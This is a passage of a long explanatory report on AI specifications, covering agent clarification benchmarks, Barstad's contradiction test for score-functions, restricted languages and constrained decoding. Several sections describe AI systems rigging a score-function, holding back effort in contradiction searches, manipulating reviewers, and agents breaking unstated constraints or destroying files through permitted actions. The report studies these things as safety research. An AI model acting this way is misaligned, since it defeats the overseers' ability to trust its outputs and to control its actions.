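The search found five conflicts, or perhaps four, which is a small number for a document of this size. But it covered only pairs of rules, and nobody knows how many conflicts it missed. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the report and have begun discussing the cases internally.

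### Whether agents ask before they act

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies AI research assistants, distinguishes three responses to an incomplete request: the assistant may ask the user a question, state an assumption and proceed, or show no sign of having noticed. A stated assumption lets the user correct a written answer afterwards. It is less useful when an agent deletes files or sends messages, because the user may learn of the assumption too late.

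Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested how agents handle incomplete instructions. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder, and wrote seven versions of each. One version gave full information. In the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They tested five recent models in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. Each combination had three attempts at every version, for a total of 20,160 runs. An attempt succeeded only if the agent finished the original task and kept to all the original constraints, including any missing from the request.

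| Information in the request | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Estimate for both if agents' questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
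| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

A missing goal usually leaves the work visibly unfinished, so the user learns that something was wrong. When constraints were missing, agents finished the task as often as they did with full information. But they broke a constraint in every task they finished, and someone who checked only the result might not have noticed.

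The zero in the last row is partly due to the design of the test. Huang, Li and colleagues supplied tools that reached protected information or acted outside the constraints, then removed the instruction not to do so. A person without that instruction might also have used them. The result shows that the agents' habits gave little protection when a prohibited method was available and looked useful, but it doesn't establish that agents break an unstated rule in every ordinary job.

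Agents rarely asked for clarification. Across the six incomplete versions, they did so in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth. The rates varied more between harnesses than between models, so the software around a model can considerably affect how often an agent asks.

Nobody answered the agents' questions during the test. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang, Li and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result when it had complete information. This nearly tripled the success rate when goals were missing, but raised it only from 0 to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Since agents with complete information succeeded about three-quarters of the time, the 3.2% implies that agents asked questions in roughly 4% of runs with missing constraints, assuming those tasks were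 of average difficulty. A missing constraint is much easier to overlook than a missing goal because the agent can carry on without it.

Some tools decide when to ask a question by comparing a model's own samples, so collapse limits them too. Richter and Papadakis simulated one such tool with GPT-4.1-mini. The tool asks a question when the sampled programs differ, and a second model that knows the intended program answers it. On the ambiguous MBPP exercises, the share of correct solutions rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, well below the 75.8% the model achieved with the original descriptions. In 23.0% of the exercises, the tool returned a wrong program without asking a question.

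Even when the model asked a question, it could ask about the wrong thing, because it based its questions on differences between the programs it had sampled. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the question will be about empty lists. By the end of the simulated conversations, the sampled programs agreed with each other on every exercise, but on 48.7% of the exercises they were all wrong.

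Models can do better when told to look for ambiguities. In *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026), six models examined a description of a scientific analysis before any code was written. Each could report up to three ambiguities per run, with two possible interpretations of each. Over 60 runs, they reported 172 ambiguities out of a possible 180. A model may report the maximum of three whether or not all three matter, so this count alone is little evidence of their quality. But it suggests that a model that adopts one interpretation without comment may still be able to describe others.

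Asking the user about every open choice would be a poor solution. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, finds that excess questions can waste users' effort without improving results, and that the irrelevant information they add can cancel the benefit of the useful answers. Users may also be unable to answer. The traveller with 20 open choices would probably not welcome 20 questions, especially about choices that don't matter to them.

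*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, tests agents on tasks with gaps and contradictions that they discover only as they work. An agent's score is the harmonic mean of the share of its questions that are relevant and the share of the gaps that its questions cover. Suppose a task has four gaps. An agent that asks 20 questions, four of which cover all the gaps, scores 0.33. An agent that asks three questions, each covering a different gap, scores 0.86 even though it misses one.

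Agents in *HiL-Bench* failed in several ways. Some were confident in a wrong belief and did not notice that information was missing. Others recognised that they were uncertain but made the mistake anyway, or asked broad questions that did not help. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to raise its score improved both its questions and its success on the tasks, including in areas it was not trained on.

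*CLEAT* (2026) also trains agents to ask questions. In one test, its agent asked a question before answering 85.6% of the vague instructions. For 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear, it correctly judged whether a question was needed. Some other methods that asked at a similar rate were much worse at that judgement.

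## When the only admitted output is wrong

Answering an agent's questions or adding conditions can narrow a specification until it admits only one output, but that output may still be wrong. A specification that admits only correct answers has no wiggle-room, because two correct answers to the same question cannot contradict each other. The rule "answer yes whenever someone asks whether a number is prime" also has no wiggle-room, but it gives the wrong answer for 9.

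Silva and colleagues draw the same distinction for computer programs. They call their certificates intrinsic because they depend only on the specification. The human annotators' labels in the Dafny-Synthesis benchmark are extrinsic because they also depend on the task. So even when a specification is certified as strong, someone still has to compare it with its task.

### Arguing for both sides

Barstad wanted to use the absence of contradictions as evidence that people can trust an AI system's arguments, even about claims they can't check directly. In his proposal, the system breaks an argument into small steps, each with its own assumptions and conclusion. Separate software predicts whether human reviewers would agree with each step, and a score-function combines the predictions into a score for the whole argument.

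The system's job is to get the highest score it can, whether or not the conclusion is true. Barstad's contradiction test uses this by requesting a high-scoring argument that a claim is true and, separately, a high-scoring argument that it is false. If both requests succeed, the score-function has given a high score to an argument for at least one false conclusion, and nobody should trust its scores. People can learn this without knowing which argument is wrong.

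Suppose the claim is that a program sorts every list correctly, and reviewers tend to accept the step "it passed 10,000 tests, so it works on every list". An argument that uses this step scores well. If the program has a rare bug, an opposing argument that includes a list it sorts wrongly also scores well, and the contradiction shows that the score-function is too lenient. Its designers can forbid the faulty step and try again. But if the program is correct, the same step causes no contradiction, so the designers need to test the score-function on many claims.

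If neither request succeeds, the score-function leaves the claim unsettled. A score-function that gave every argument a score of zero would never reward a contradiction, but it would be useless. Barstad therefore also wants a score-function to have "reach", meaning that on a wide range of questions it gives a high score to an argument for some answer.

He also describes how a score-function could pass the test dishonestly. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Someone who wanted people to believe that P equals NP could write a score-function that gives high scores to all arguments with that conclusion and to no others. The function would pass however bad those arguments were, because no argument for the opposite conclusion could score well. An AI system free to write any score-function could even submit a copy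 of itself, which would then approve whichever consistent set of conclusions it preferred.

### How likely a tight specification is to be correct

Call a specification tight if it has no wiggle-room, and correct if it forces correct outputs. The chance that a tight specification is correct depends on how often incorrect ones are also tight. Let b be the share of candidate specifications that are correct, and let t be the share of the others that are tight. All the correct ones are tight, so a tight specification is correct with probability

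b / (b + (1 − b)t).

Suppose 10% of candidate specifications are correct (b) and 20% of the wrong ones are tight (t). Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are correct and 180 are tight but wrong, so a tight one is correct only 36% of the time. If t is 1%, only nine are tight but wrong, and the probability rises to 92%. A low t is not enough if correct specifications are very rare. If b and t are both 1%, the probability is about 50%, and if no candidate is correct, it is zero.

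The Dafny-Synthesis results give a rough estimate of these quantities. The table assumes that every task has one right answer for each input and the annotators were right except where a certificate of weakness proved them wrong.

| | Captures the task | Does not capture the task |
|---|---|---|
| Admits one output for every input | 166 | 1 |
| Admits several outputs for some input | 0 | 51 |

Only one of the 52 specifications that failed to capture their task was tight, so t is about 2%. Of the 167 tight specifications, 166 (99.4%) were correct. Much of that is due to b being high, since 76% of all the specifications were correct. If b were 10% and t stayed the same, 85% of tight specifications would be correct.

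There are two reasons to expect a higher t elsewhere. First, Silva and colleagues left out specifications that annotators had labelled "wrong" because the programs had nothing to do with their tasks, and some of those were probably tight. Second, the language models that produced the remaining specifications were trying to describe the task, whereas a system with an aim of its own could search for a tight specification that favoured a conclusion that served that aim. It could propose such specifications even if they were very rare among all the candidates.

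### What makes a wrong specification less likely to be tight

Barstad lists three ways a score-function might become tight. It might reliably separate good human judgements from bad ones, which is what he wants. It might contain enough intelligence to reason to particular conclusions, or it might have a bias towards them written into its code. The last two are harder if the function can't detect which conclusion an argument supports.

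For example, suppose someone rigs a score-function in favour of the false claim that 667 is prime. The argument against the claim has two steps: 23 × 29 = 667, and a product of two whole numbers greater than 1 is not prime. A function that takes the conclusion into account can give this argument a low score. A function that scores each step in isolation has to reject one of the steps. If it rejected the general step, it would also reject arguments about countless other numbers. Rejecting the multiplication would not be enough, because the system could still get 667 by calculating 23 × 29 as 23 × 30 − 23.

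It also helps to require that a specification lead to correct conclusions on many questions that people can check, such as what a program will output or how a cheap experiment will turn out. Suppose that, of the 180 tight but wrong specifications in the earlier example, 171 lead to arbitrary answers and nine are wrong only about a single claim that nobody can check. Each of the 171 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of leading to the correct answers on ten independent yes-or-no questions. Ten questions would therefore remove nearly all of them and raise the probability that a tight specification is correct from 36% to 92%. Further questions would hardly raise it, because the other nine lead to the correct answer on every question that people can check.

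Barstad argues that such narrow exceptions are hard to build. He compares them to a bowl that is watertight except on Sunday afternoons, which is harder to make than one that never leaks. The comparison is less convincing for software, where a single extra line can create an exception, as Barstad acknowledges. To address this, he proposes limiting what score-functions can contain and rewarding short ones, so that adding an exception loses points.

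People still have to choose those limits. The alignment researcher johnswentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argued that people usually get poor results when they outsource thinking they could not do themselves. His uncle, who works in the septic business, hired someone to write an app to track customers. He could see that it was slow and full of bugs, but he couldn't tell which developers were competent. One commenter replied that people outsource such work all the time because checking it is often easier than doing it.

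In an exchange with Barstad, johnswentworth objected that avoiding contradictions is not enough to make a score-function reward truth, and Barstad agreed. johnswentworth also asked why limits written by people should make a tight score-function more trustworthy if those people don't understand what they are doing. That objection seems right about the choice of limits, because people need a good deal of expertise to judge whether a set of limits makes t 20% or 1%, even if they need little to notice that two arguments reach opposite conclusions.

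### Contradictions that nobody finds

A contradiction counts against a score-function whatever the motives of the person who finds it, but the value of failing to find one as evidence depends on how good the search was. Even for short programs, DafnyCert's automatic search failed to find a second permissible output for 268 of 3,323 weak specifications, or about 8%. For 96 of these, the search had tried at least 50 valid inputs and had alternative programs that passed verification, but found no difference in their outputs.

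If a search for contradictory arguments also missed 8% of the specifications that were not tight, the 92% in the example would fall to about 55%. Silva and colleagues could avoid this problem by proving separately that a specification admits only one output. No comparable proof is available for a score-function that depends on predictions of what people will find convincing.

A search can also fail because the system running it holds back. If the system never produced a contradiction, every candidate would pass, and the probability that any given one was correct would stay at 10%. Barstad therefore assumes that the system tries to maximise its score on every request, including requests to argue for conclusions it would rather people did not believe. He asks how to ensure this but jokingly leaves the answer as an exercise for the reader.

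His general idea is to have AI systems compete, with points for exposing contradictions that others deny. He acknowledges that the selection process might never find a system that makes an earnest effort every time. The assumption that it will find one looks like the weakest premise of the test, which is meant for systems whose aims nobody trusts.

### Errors that people share

A score-function based on human judgement can also be tight because people all make the same mistake. In a well-known puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers the contestant a switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two-thirds of the time, but many people are sure it makes no difference. If reviewers accept "two doors are left, so each has a 50% chance" and reject any argument for two-thirds,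 the score-function passes the contradiction test with the wrong answer.

Breaking the argument into smaller steps can expose this mistake. There are nine equally likely combinations of the car's position and the contestant's first choice, and switching wins in the six where they differ. Reviewers who go through the cases one at a time will probably accept each of them. If they still accept the 50% argument, both answers get high scores and the contradiction becomes visible.

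Barstad also suggests giving special attention to reviewers who are hard to fool. A step that only 1% of them reject would still deserve suspicion if they reject fewer than 0.1% of steps of most kinds. However, he would identify such reviewers partly by how hard it is to convince them of inconsistent claims, and by that measure someone who holds a false belief firmly and consistently would also seem hard to fool.

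Software that predicts people's answers would do most of the reviewing, and it could have errors too. Testing it means showing real people what the system writes, which Barstad is reluctant to do because a superintelligent system might manipulate them. He suggests trusting a prediction only when several systems built on different principles agree. That would help when the systems' errors are unrelated, but Richter and Papadakis's results on harmful collapse show that the agreed answer can still be wrong.

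In a related proposal, AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge picks the winner. The judge follows one line of the discussion, whereas Barstad wants predictions about every step of an argument, made for reviewers who need not know what the whole argument is about. A debate also has only one winner, even if either side could have convinced the judge. "AI safety via debate" suggests asking judges for their opinion after each statement, because opinions that keep swinging until the end are a sign that the method isn't working. Barstad thinks debate may need less computing power and may suit systems of roughly human ability better. Neither method detects a mistake that every judge makes and no available argument can correct, because opinions would settle early and always on the same side.

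### Arguments that people cannot check in pieces

Barstad accepts that some arguments may be beyond human understanding however finely a system divides them into steps. A single step may depend on dozens of unfamiliar concepts. He is cautiously optimistic, because there are often many ways to argue for the same conclusion and the system needs to find only one that people can follow. Reviewers could also approve rules of inference and let a computer check that each step obeys them.

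Long arguments need very reliable steps. If each step in a 1,000-step argument has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. A system arguing for a false claim needs only one bad step that reviewers will accept, and a longer argument gives it more places to put one.

One reader objected to the premise that good arguments should never support contradictory conclusions. There may be good arguments both for and against building a town bypass, for example. Barstad replied that he meant a stricter kind of argument, one that shows that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. The conclusion can be uncertain, such as "the bypass will probably reduce traffic", as long as each step towards it is firm. He considers it an open question how much people could settle with such arguments outside mathematics and software.

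If neither side of a question has an argument that people can check, the score-function gives no answer and does little harm. A false claim with a short, persuasive argument is more dangerous when the true claim has no such argument. In the puzzle with the doors, reviewers could discover their mistake because they had only nine cases to check. If there had been nine billion cases and no shorter argument, only the wrong answer would have scored well, and an honest search would have found no contradiction.

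## Restricted languages and function-builders

One way to shrink an admitted set is to demand more of the output, as when a sorted list must also be a rearrangement of the input. Another is to limit what the system can express at all. Someone who can reply only by filling in a date and choosing one of three cities cannot send a poem or a threat, although nobody wrote a rule against either. If L is the set of outputs that the language can express, the admitted set becomes

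A(x) = {y ∈ L : Q(x, y)}.

To write a condition that excludes an unwanted output, people usually have to anticipate that output, or at least its kind. A restricted language excludes nearly everything by default, so its designers instead have to anticipate the outputs they want.

### Barstad's function-builders

In Barstad's function-builders, the restricted language is the set of parts and rules that an AI system must use to build any function it proposes. He compares this language to regular expressions, the short patterns programmers use to search text, but wants something more expressive and easier to use. In his proposal, function-builders make it harder for AI systems to submit rigged score-functions.

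In the simplest kind of builder, people write the whole function except for a few numbers, which the system sets. Five numbers with ten possible values each give 100,000 functions, few enough for a computer to test them all. A richer builder lets the system combine approved parts. If it can arrange ten parts from a kit of 20 in a row, with repeats allowed, it can write 20¹⁰ functions, or about 10 trillion.

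Barstad suggests further limits for score-functions. People can write a fixed skeleton and let the system fill in only certain gaps, again using the kit. The function may use what reviewers would say about an argument, but only in answer to questions from a fixed list. "Is it clear how to read this statement?" could be on the list, while "Does this argument conclude that P equals NP?" could not. People can also restrict the information given to each part of the function. The part that scores a single step doesn't need the rest of the argument, and the part that combines the scores doesn't need the topic.

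He also proposes capping the length of the code. With the kit of 20 parts, shortening the row from ten parts to five cuts the number of functions from 10 trillion to 3.2 million. The cap also leaves little room for special cases, since singling out one claim among a million takes about 20 bits.

For the arguments themselves, Barstad recommends asking what to allow instead of what to forbid. A system could fill in templates such as "__ is not prime, because __ × __ = __". A computer can check every sentence of this form, and the system cannot add a persuasive aside.

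He leaves the details to whoever designs the builder. If the designers don't know how strict to be, they could let a system propose builders, but they would then need rules for that choice too.

### A counted example

Suppose a function receives four yes-or-no inputs, x1 to x4, and returns yes or no. There are 16 combinations of inputs, and the function can answer each in two ways, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such functions. A conjunction of literals joins some of the inputs with "and", with or without a "not" in front of each, as in "x1 and not x4". Each input can appear as it is, appear with "not" or be absent, which gives only 3⁴ = 81 conjunctions. (The one with no inputs always returns yes.)

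If a specification requires the answer to equal x1 whenever x4 is no, it fixes the answer for eight of the 16 combinations and leaves the other eight open, so 2⁸ = 256 functions satisfy it. Only two of them are conjunctions: "x1" and "x1 and not x4". Restricting the language to conjunctions therefore reduces the freedom from eight bits to one for the same specification.

| Language | Functions it can express | Functions that also meet the specification |
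|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions of literals | 81 | 2 |
| Conjunctions, or the same with "or" instead of "and" | 154 | 3 |
| "And" and "or" in any combination, but no "not" | 168 | 6 |
| Anything that does not read x4 | 256 | 1 |
| Anything | 65,536 | 256 |

The size of a language is a poor guide to how many candidates it leaves. The languages with 154 and 168 functions are about the same size, but one leaves three candidates and the other six. (The 168 include the functions that always return yes or always return no.) Hiding x4 permits three times as many functions as the conjunctions do, but leaves only one candidate. A function that can't read x4 must give the same answer whether x4 is yes or no, and the specification already fixes the answer when x4 is no. Barstad's limits on which inputs a function can read may therefore rule out more candidates than limits on its complexity.

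The two conjunctions still give different outputs when x1 and x4 are both yes, so one more example of that kind would decide between them. Without the restriction, it would take eight more examples to leave only one function.

### Searching a restricted language for a program

Computer scientists have studied conditions combined with restricted languages since well before language models could write code. *SyGuS-Comp 2016* (Alur, Fisman and colleagues, 2016) defines syntax-guided synthesis as a computer's search for a function that satisfies a logical formula and that a given grammar can express. According to *What's Decidable about Syntax-Guided Synthesis?* (2015), the formula may specify the function completely, for example by giving a simple but slow program for it, or specify only part of its behaviour.

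Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. The formula requires the result to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The grammar allows x, y, 0, 1, addition, and expressions of the form "if one thing is at most another, then this, otherwise that".

A common method, counterexample-guided synthesis, generates a candidate and uses a verifier to check whether it satisfies the formula for every input. If it doesn't, the verifier returns an input on which the candidate fails, and every later candidate must be correct on that input.

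| Candidate | Input on which it fails | Correct answer there |
|---|---|---|
| x | x = 0, y = 1 | 1 |
| y | x = 1, y = 0 | 1 |
| 1 | x = 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | 1 |
| if x ≤ 0 then y, otherwise x | x = 2, y = 3 | 3 |
| if x ≤ y then y, otherwise x | none | – |

*Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) points out that this method tries candidates in order of increasing size, so it tends to return the simplest solution. When the specification is weak, size therefore determines which solution is returned. In the four-input example, the search would return "x1" without trying "x1 and not x4".

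The fifth candidate in the table fits all four of the inputs collected by then but is wrong. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (2019) calls such candidates spurious and proves that their potential number grows as the grammar becomes more expressive. Removing parts of the grammar reduces that number but can also remove the solution. Without "if", this grammar can express only sums, and no sum of x, y, 0 and 1 always equals the larger of x and y.

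When a verifier covers every input, spurious candidates only waste time, but they are more dangerous when people have only a few examples to test against. If the five inputs in the table were the only tests and (2, 3) were missing, the wrong function would pass.

### Restricting what a language model writes

A language model draws its output one token, or short piece of text, at a time. In constrained decoding, a checker works out before each draw which tokens could still lead to a valid output. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draws from the tokens that are left. The model can stop only when its output is valid.

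The checker may enforce a grammar or something stricter. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that enforces the type rules of the programming language TypeScript, which record whether a value is a number, a piece of text or something else. In one example, a model has written "parseInt(num", where num is a number but parseInt requires text. A grammar would allow the model to close the bracket there, but the type checker rejects that and searches for chains of operations that turn a number into text, so the model has to continue with something like ".toString()".

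Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. Only about 6% of compilation errors were grammar errors, and the rest were type errors. On two sets of programming exercises, enforcing types reduced compilation errors by 75.3% and 52.1%, whereas enforcing grammar alone would have prevented 9.0% and 4.9%. The relative increase in the share of programs that worked correctly was much smaller, at 3.5% for new programs and 5.0% for translations of existing ones. Most of the programs already compiled, and a program can obey every type rule and still compute the wrong thing.

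The checking made generation about 39% slower on one set of exercises and 52% slower on the other. Some errors remained because, after the checker rejected a token, the model sometimes produced aimless text until it reached the length or time limit. Newer models make fewer type errors on exercises this easy, so the gains would probably be smaller today.

Constrained decoding can also change which of the valid outputs a model is most likely to produce. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Answers that start with A are invalid 99% of the time, and answers that start with B are always valid.

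| Output | No restriction | Constrained decoding | Discarding invalid answers and drawing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, starts with A | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| Valid, starts with B | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |
| Invalid | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

The checker accepts A because a valid continuation exists, then forces the model into that continuation, even if the model gave it a low probability. Drawing again until an answer is valid preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid answers. This takes about nine draws on average here, and would take far more with a model that seldom produced valid answers. Both methods enforce the same language, so they allow the same outputs, but they select among those outputs differently.

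Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking out invalid tokens cannot make the correct answer less likely as long as the mask admits that answer and the prompt, expected format and preceding reasoning stay the same. Let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at step t on the way to the correct answer y*. Masking changes the probability of y* from P(y*) to

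P(y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

No Zₜ is greater than 1, so the result is at least P(y*), unless the mask excludes y*, which makes its probability zero. This guarantee is modest. In the table, if the correct answer starts with B, its probability stays at 10%, while A gets nearly all of the probability that the mask frees.

### What restrictions cost in quality

Format restrictions can make a model's answers worse even without a mask. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave models problems in mathematics, science and logic and asked for the answers in formats such as JSON, a standard way of labelling data for software. For six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for masking. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the requested format recovered most of the lost accuracy.

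Three recent closed models performed about as well, and sometimes better, when asked to use a particular format. But when the software also enforced XML (another labelling format), GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy in mathematics fell 59.4 points from 88.9%. Lee and colleagues treat this as a fault specific to that model.

The effect also depends on what the restriction excludes. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that limits based on knowledge of the answer, such as "exactly eight letters", gave the most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%. Limits on the reasoning were less reliable. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

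In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) reports a much larger loss with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. The model had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries with a title, date, time, duration, attendee and topic. When the prompt only described the format, every entry was valid and 91.5% were correct. When the software enforced the format, every entry was still valid but only 48.0% were correct. In 102 of the 104 failures, the only mistake was the duration. For example, when asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model entered 180 minutes.

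This result probably doesn't contradict the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, although it appears to. All the entries were valid without enforcement, so a mask that admitted every valid entry would have removed almost nothing. More likely, the prompts differed or the mask excluded the model's usual way of writing an entry, such as its order of fields. A designer may not notice that a format is too strict, because every output still passes the check.

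Many restricted languages are domain-specific languages, designed for a single field of work such as describing computer chips, querying databases or writing proofs. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 18 of them. On average, 31.37% of the outputs were valid in the language and only 11.64% did what the task required. Differences between languages accounted for 77% of the variation in correctness, and differences between models for 8%. The test did not include the leading closed models, which would probably have done better. But training data contains few examples of a rare language, so when a model is restricted to one, unfamiliarity may reduce its accuracy more than the restriction improves it.

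A small, regular language can avoid much of this problem. *Anka* (Al Mazrouei, 2025) introduces a language for processing tables of data, in which each operation has exactly one form and each intermediate result must have a name. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had never seen the language, learned it from about 100 lines of instructions and wrote valid programs 99.9% of the time. It solved 100% of tasks with three to five operations in sequence when using Anka, and 60% when using Python, a general-purpose language it knew well.

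Al Mazrouei attributes the difference to the number of choices each language allows. If Python allows three ways to write each of five steps, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to write the same computation, or nearly eight bits of freedom, whereas Anka allows only one. All 243 programs would return the same result, but the extra choices gave the model opportunities to go wrong. In 42% of the Python failures, it reused a variable name and lost an earlier result.

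The evidence for Anka is thin. There were only ten tasks of this kind, and the published results by category omit 20 tasks written specifically to trigger common errors. The paper defines accuracy as the share of tasks solved, but some of its figures, such as 96.7% on ten tasks, can't be shares of whole tasks. On ten "hard" tasks with complicated conditions, Anka scored 90% and Python scored 100%.

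People who ask for a program in ordinary words often can't read the resulting code, particularly if it is in a specialised language, so they are unlikely to notice its errors. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) proposes another restricted language in which they can state what the code should do. It reads almost like ordinary English but has an exact definition, so a computer can check the code against what they wrote.

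### Why restricted programs are easier to check

A computer can always answer questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", but questions about its behaviour are harder. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, applies to any general-purpose language. It states that no procedure can correctly tell for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

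No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever returns 0. If one could, it could also tell whether any given program p finishes, because we can write a new program that runs p and then returns 0. The new program returns 0 exactly if p finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell whether any given program finishes.

Practical tools get round this by accepting only programs they can prove harmless, so they also reject many harmless ones. A restricted language does something similar in advance. If no part in a builder's kit can delete a file, we can show that a program never deletes one by checking from its text that it uses only parts from the kit.

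If a language is simple enough, a computer can always determine whether two functions written in it ever behave differently. For example, it can compare any two functions of four binary inputs on all 16 combinations, and it can decide whether two regular expressions, in their plain textbook form, match exactly the same texts. If a function-builder uses such a language, a computer can therefore apply Barstad's test for wiggle-room, which is whether two approved functions contradict each other. No procedure can do this for every pair of programs in a general-purpose language.

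Languages in which every program finishes fall in between. One way to design such a language is to allow a loop only if the number of repetitions is fixed before it begins. These programs compute the primitive recursive functions. The answer to Turing's question of whether a program will finish is always yes for them, and anyone with enough time can find out what such a program does with a particular input by running it.

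Even in a restricted language, no algorithm can answer some questions about all of a program's inputs at once. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) gives the example of whether a function returns 0 for some input. A program in the restricted language can take an input x, run any other program p for x steps, and return 0 if p has finished and 1 if it hasn't. This program always stops, and it returns 0 for some x exactly when p eventually finishes, so answering the question for every such program would solve the halting problem.

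The same paper considers whether such a function returns 0 for exactly one input, which is even harder to settle. If a specification's condition is a function that returns 0 for every acceptable output and 1 for every other, this is the same as asking whether the specification admits exactly one output. No general test can therefore decide whether a specification admits exactly one output, even if every condition is a program that is certain to finish. Individual cases may still be provable, as DafnyCert's certificates show.

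*A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) identifies exactly which properties of these functions a computer can decide. Many properties are undecidable because the class is so large. It contains every function computable within a primitive recursive time limit, and such limits can far exceed the age of the universe. Banning endless loops therefore excludes hardly any program that finishes in a practical amount of time. Complete answers about behaviour require restricting a builder much further, or restricting the inputs.

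### Whether a less expressive language is safer

A restricted language may exclude the correct output. In the four-input example, suppose the intended function is "x1 or x4". It agrees with x1 whenever x4 is no, so it satisfies the specification, but it isn't a conjunction. If someone adds an example with x1 and x4 both yes, the answer is yes, and "x1" becomes the only conjunction that satisfies the specification. That output is wrong whenever x1 is no and x4 is yes.

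This kind of failure can be easy to detect. Any test with x1 no and x4 yes would leave no conjunction that fits all the tests, and the designers would know they had to extend the language. In a general-purpose language, some function would always fit the tests, and many of those that fit would be wrong. But the restricted language's advantage depends on someone running the right test, and a builder for grading arguments may have no such test for the most important claims.

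Permitted parts may also combine in ways nobody foresaw. Suppose the assistant that tidies a folder can rename files but cannot delete them. On many systems, renaming a file to a name already in use silently replaces the older file. If the assistant renames all 16 copies of the contract to "contract", only one copy survives. If it then renames a worthless file to "contract", that copy is lost too. Each of these 17 renames looks like tidying, but together they destroy the only thing in the folder that the owner needed.

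Designers can't inspect 10 trillion combinations of parts, but they may need to check only the 20 parts. If a property holds at the start and every part preserves it, then every combination of parts preserves it. For example, a rename that fails whenever the name is taken never destroys a file, so no sequence of such renames can destroy one. This is probably the strongest argument for builders, but it covers only properties that someone has specified. The assistant could still give the contract a meaningless name that the owner would never find.

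A language may be far more expressive than it looks. The conjunctions in the four-input example allow "not" only in front of an input. If "not" could also go in front of a whole expression, "x1 or x4" could be written as "not (not x1 and not x4)", and every other function could be written too. This would increase the number of expressible functions from 81 to 65,536.

C++ templates were intended to let programmers write one piece of code for several types of data. In 1994 Erwin Unruh used them to make the compiler list prime numbers in its error messages. Templates turned out to be Turing-complete, meaning that they can express any computation that a general-purpose language can, so Rice's theorem applies to them in full.

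Barstad's cap on length gives some protection, because ordinary computation usually takes a lot of code in a language that wasn't meant for it. The cap is weaker if the function can read large amounts of data, since a short program can follow a long list of instructions that it receives as data. Restricting the function's input prevents this. If both the size of the input and the number of steps are limited, every question about the function's behaviour can be answered in principle, though a function of 100 yes-or-no inputs already has about 10³⁰ cases.

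Restricting how a program is written doesn't necessarily restrict what it can do, either. Anka has one form for each operation, but its operations include writing files and sending data over the web, and it allows loops that may never end. A program that reads a payroll file and posts it to an outside address would be valid, just as Ray's three-hour meeting was a valid calendar entry.

One reply is to restrict effects directly, for instance by leaving out operations that reach beyond the table being processed. Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* goes further, hypothesising that even a very powerful optimiser would be safe if it could affect only a limited part of the world. It compares such an optimiser to electricity, which could do great damage but stays in its wires. The proposal is speculative and presents no results. Engineers can rely on wires because they understand the physics,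 but nobody understands nearly as well how a powerful AI system's output would influence the people who read it.

Even a well-built component has to exchange data with its surroundings. *The Specification Spectrum* notes that software with a fully verified core still depends on unverified databases and other unverified programs. Even the most restricted function possible, which answers only yes or no and so has at most one bit of freedom for any input, can cause a flood if its answer controls the gates of a dam.

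## Specifications that constrain other specifications

Whoever chooses the restricted language or writes the condition usually works from a looser description. Suppose a clinic's manager wants staff to call patients in a fair order. A programmer or a language model turns that aim into a rule such as "most urgent first, and equal urgency in order of arrival". Many programs satisfy the rule, and the clinic installs one of them to produce the day's list. The manager's aim acts as a specification for the rule, which is in turn a specification for the program. Each level leaves choices open for the level below, and a different selector may make those choices at each level.

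### Barstad's ladder

People may want further levels if they can't write a good rule themselves but can recognise some features of one. Barstad's post *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* gives an example with four levels, of which people write only the top one. In the clinic, the levels might look like this.

| Level | What it constrains | Example |
|---|---|---|
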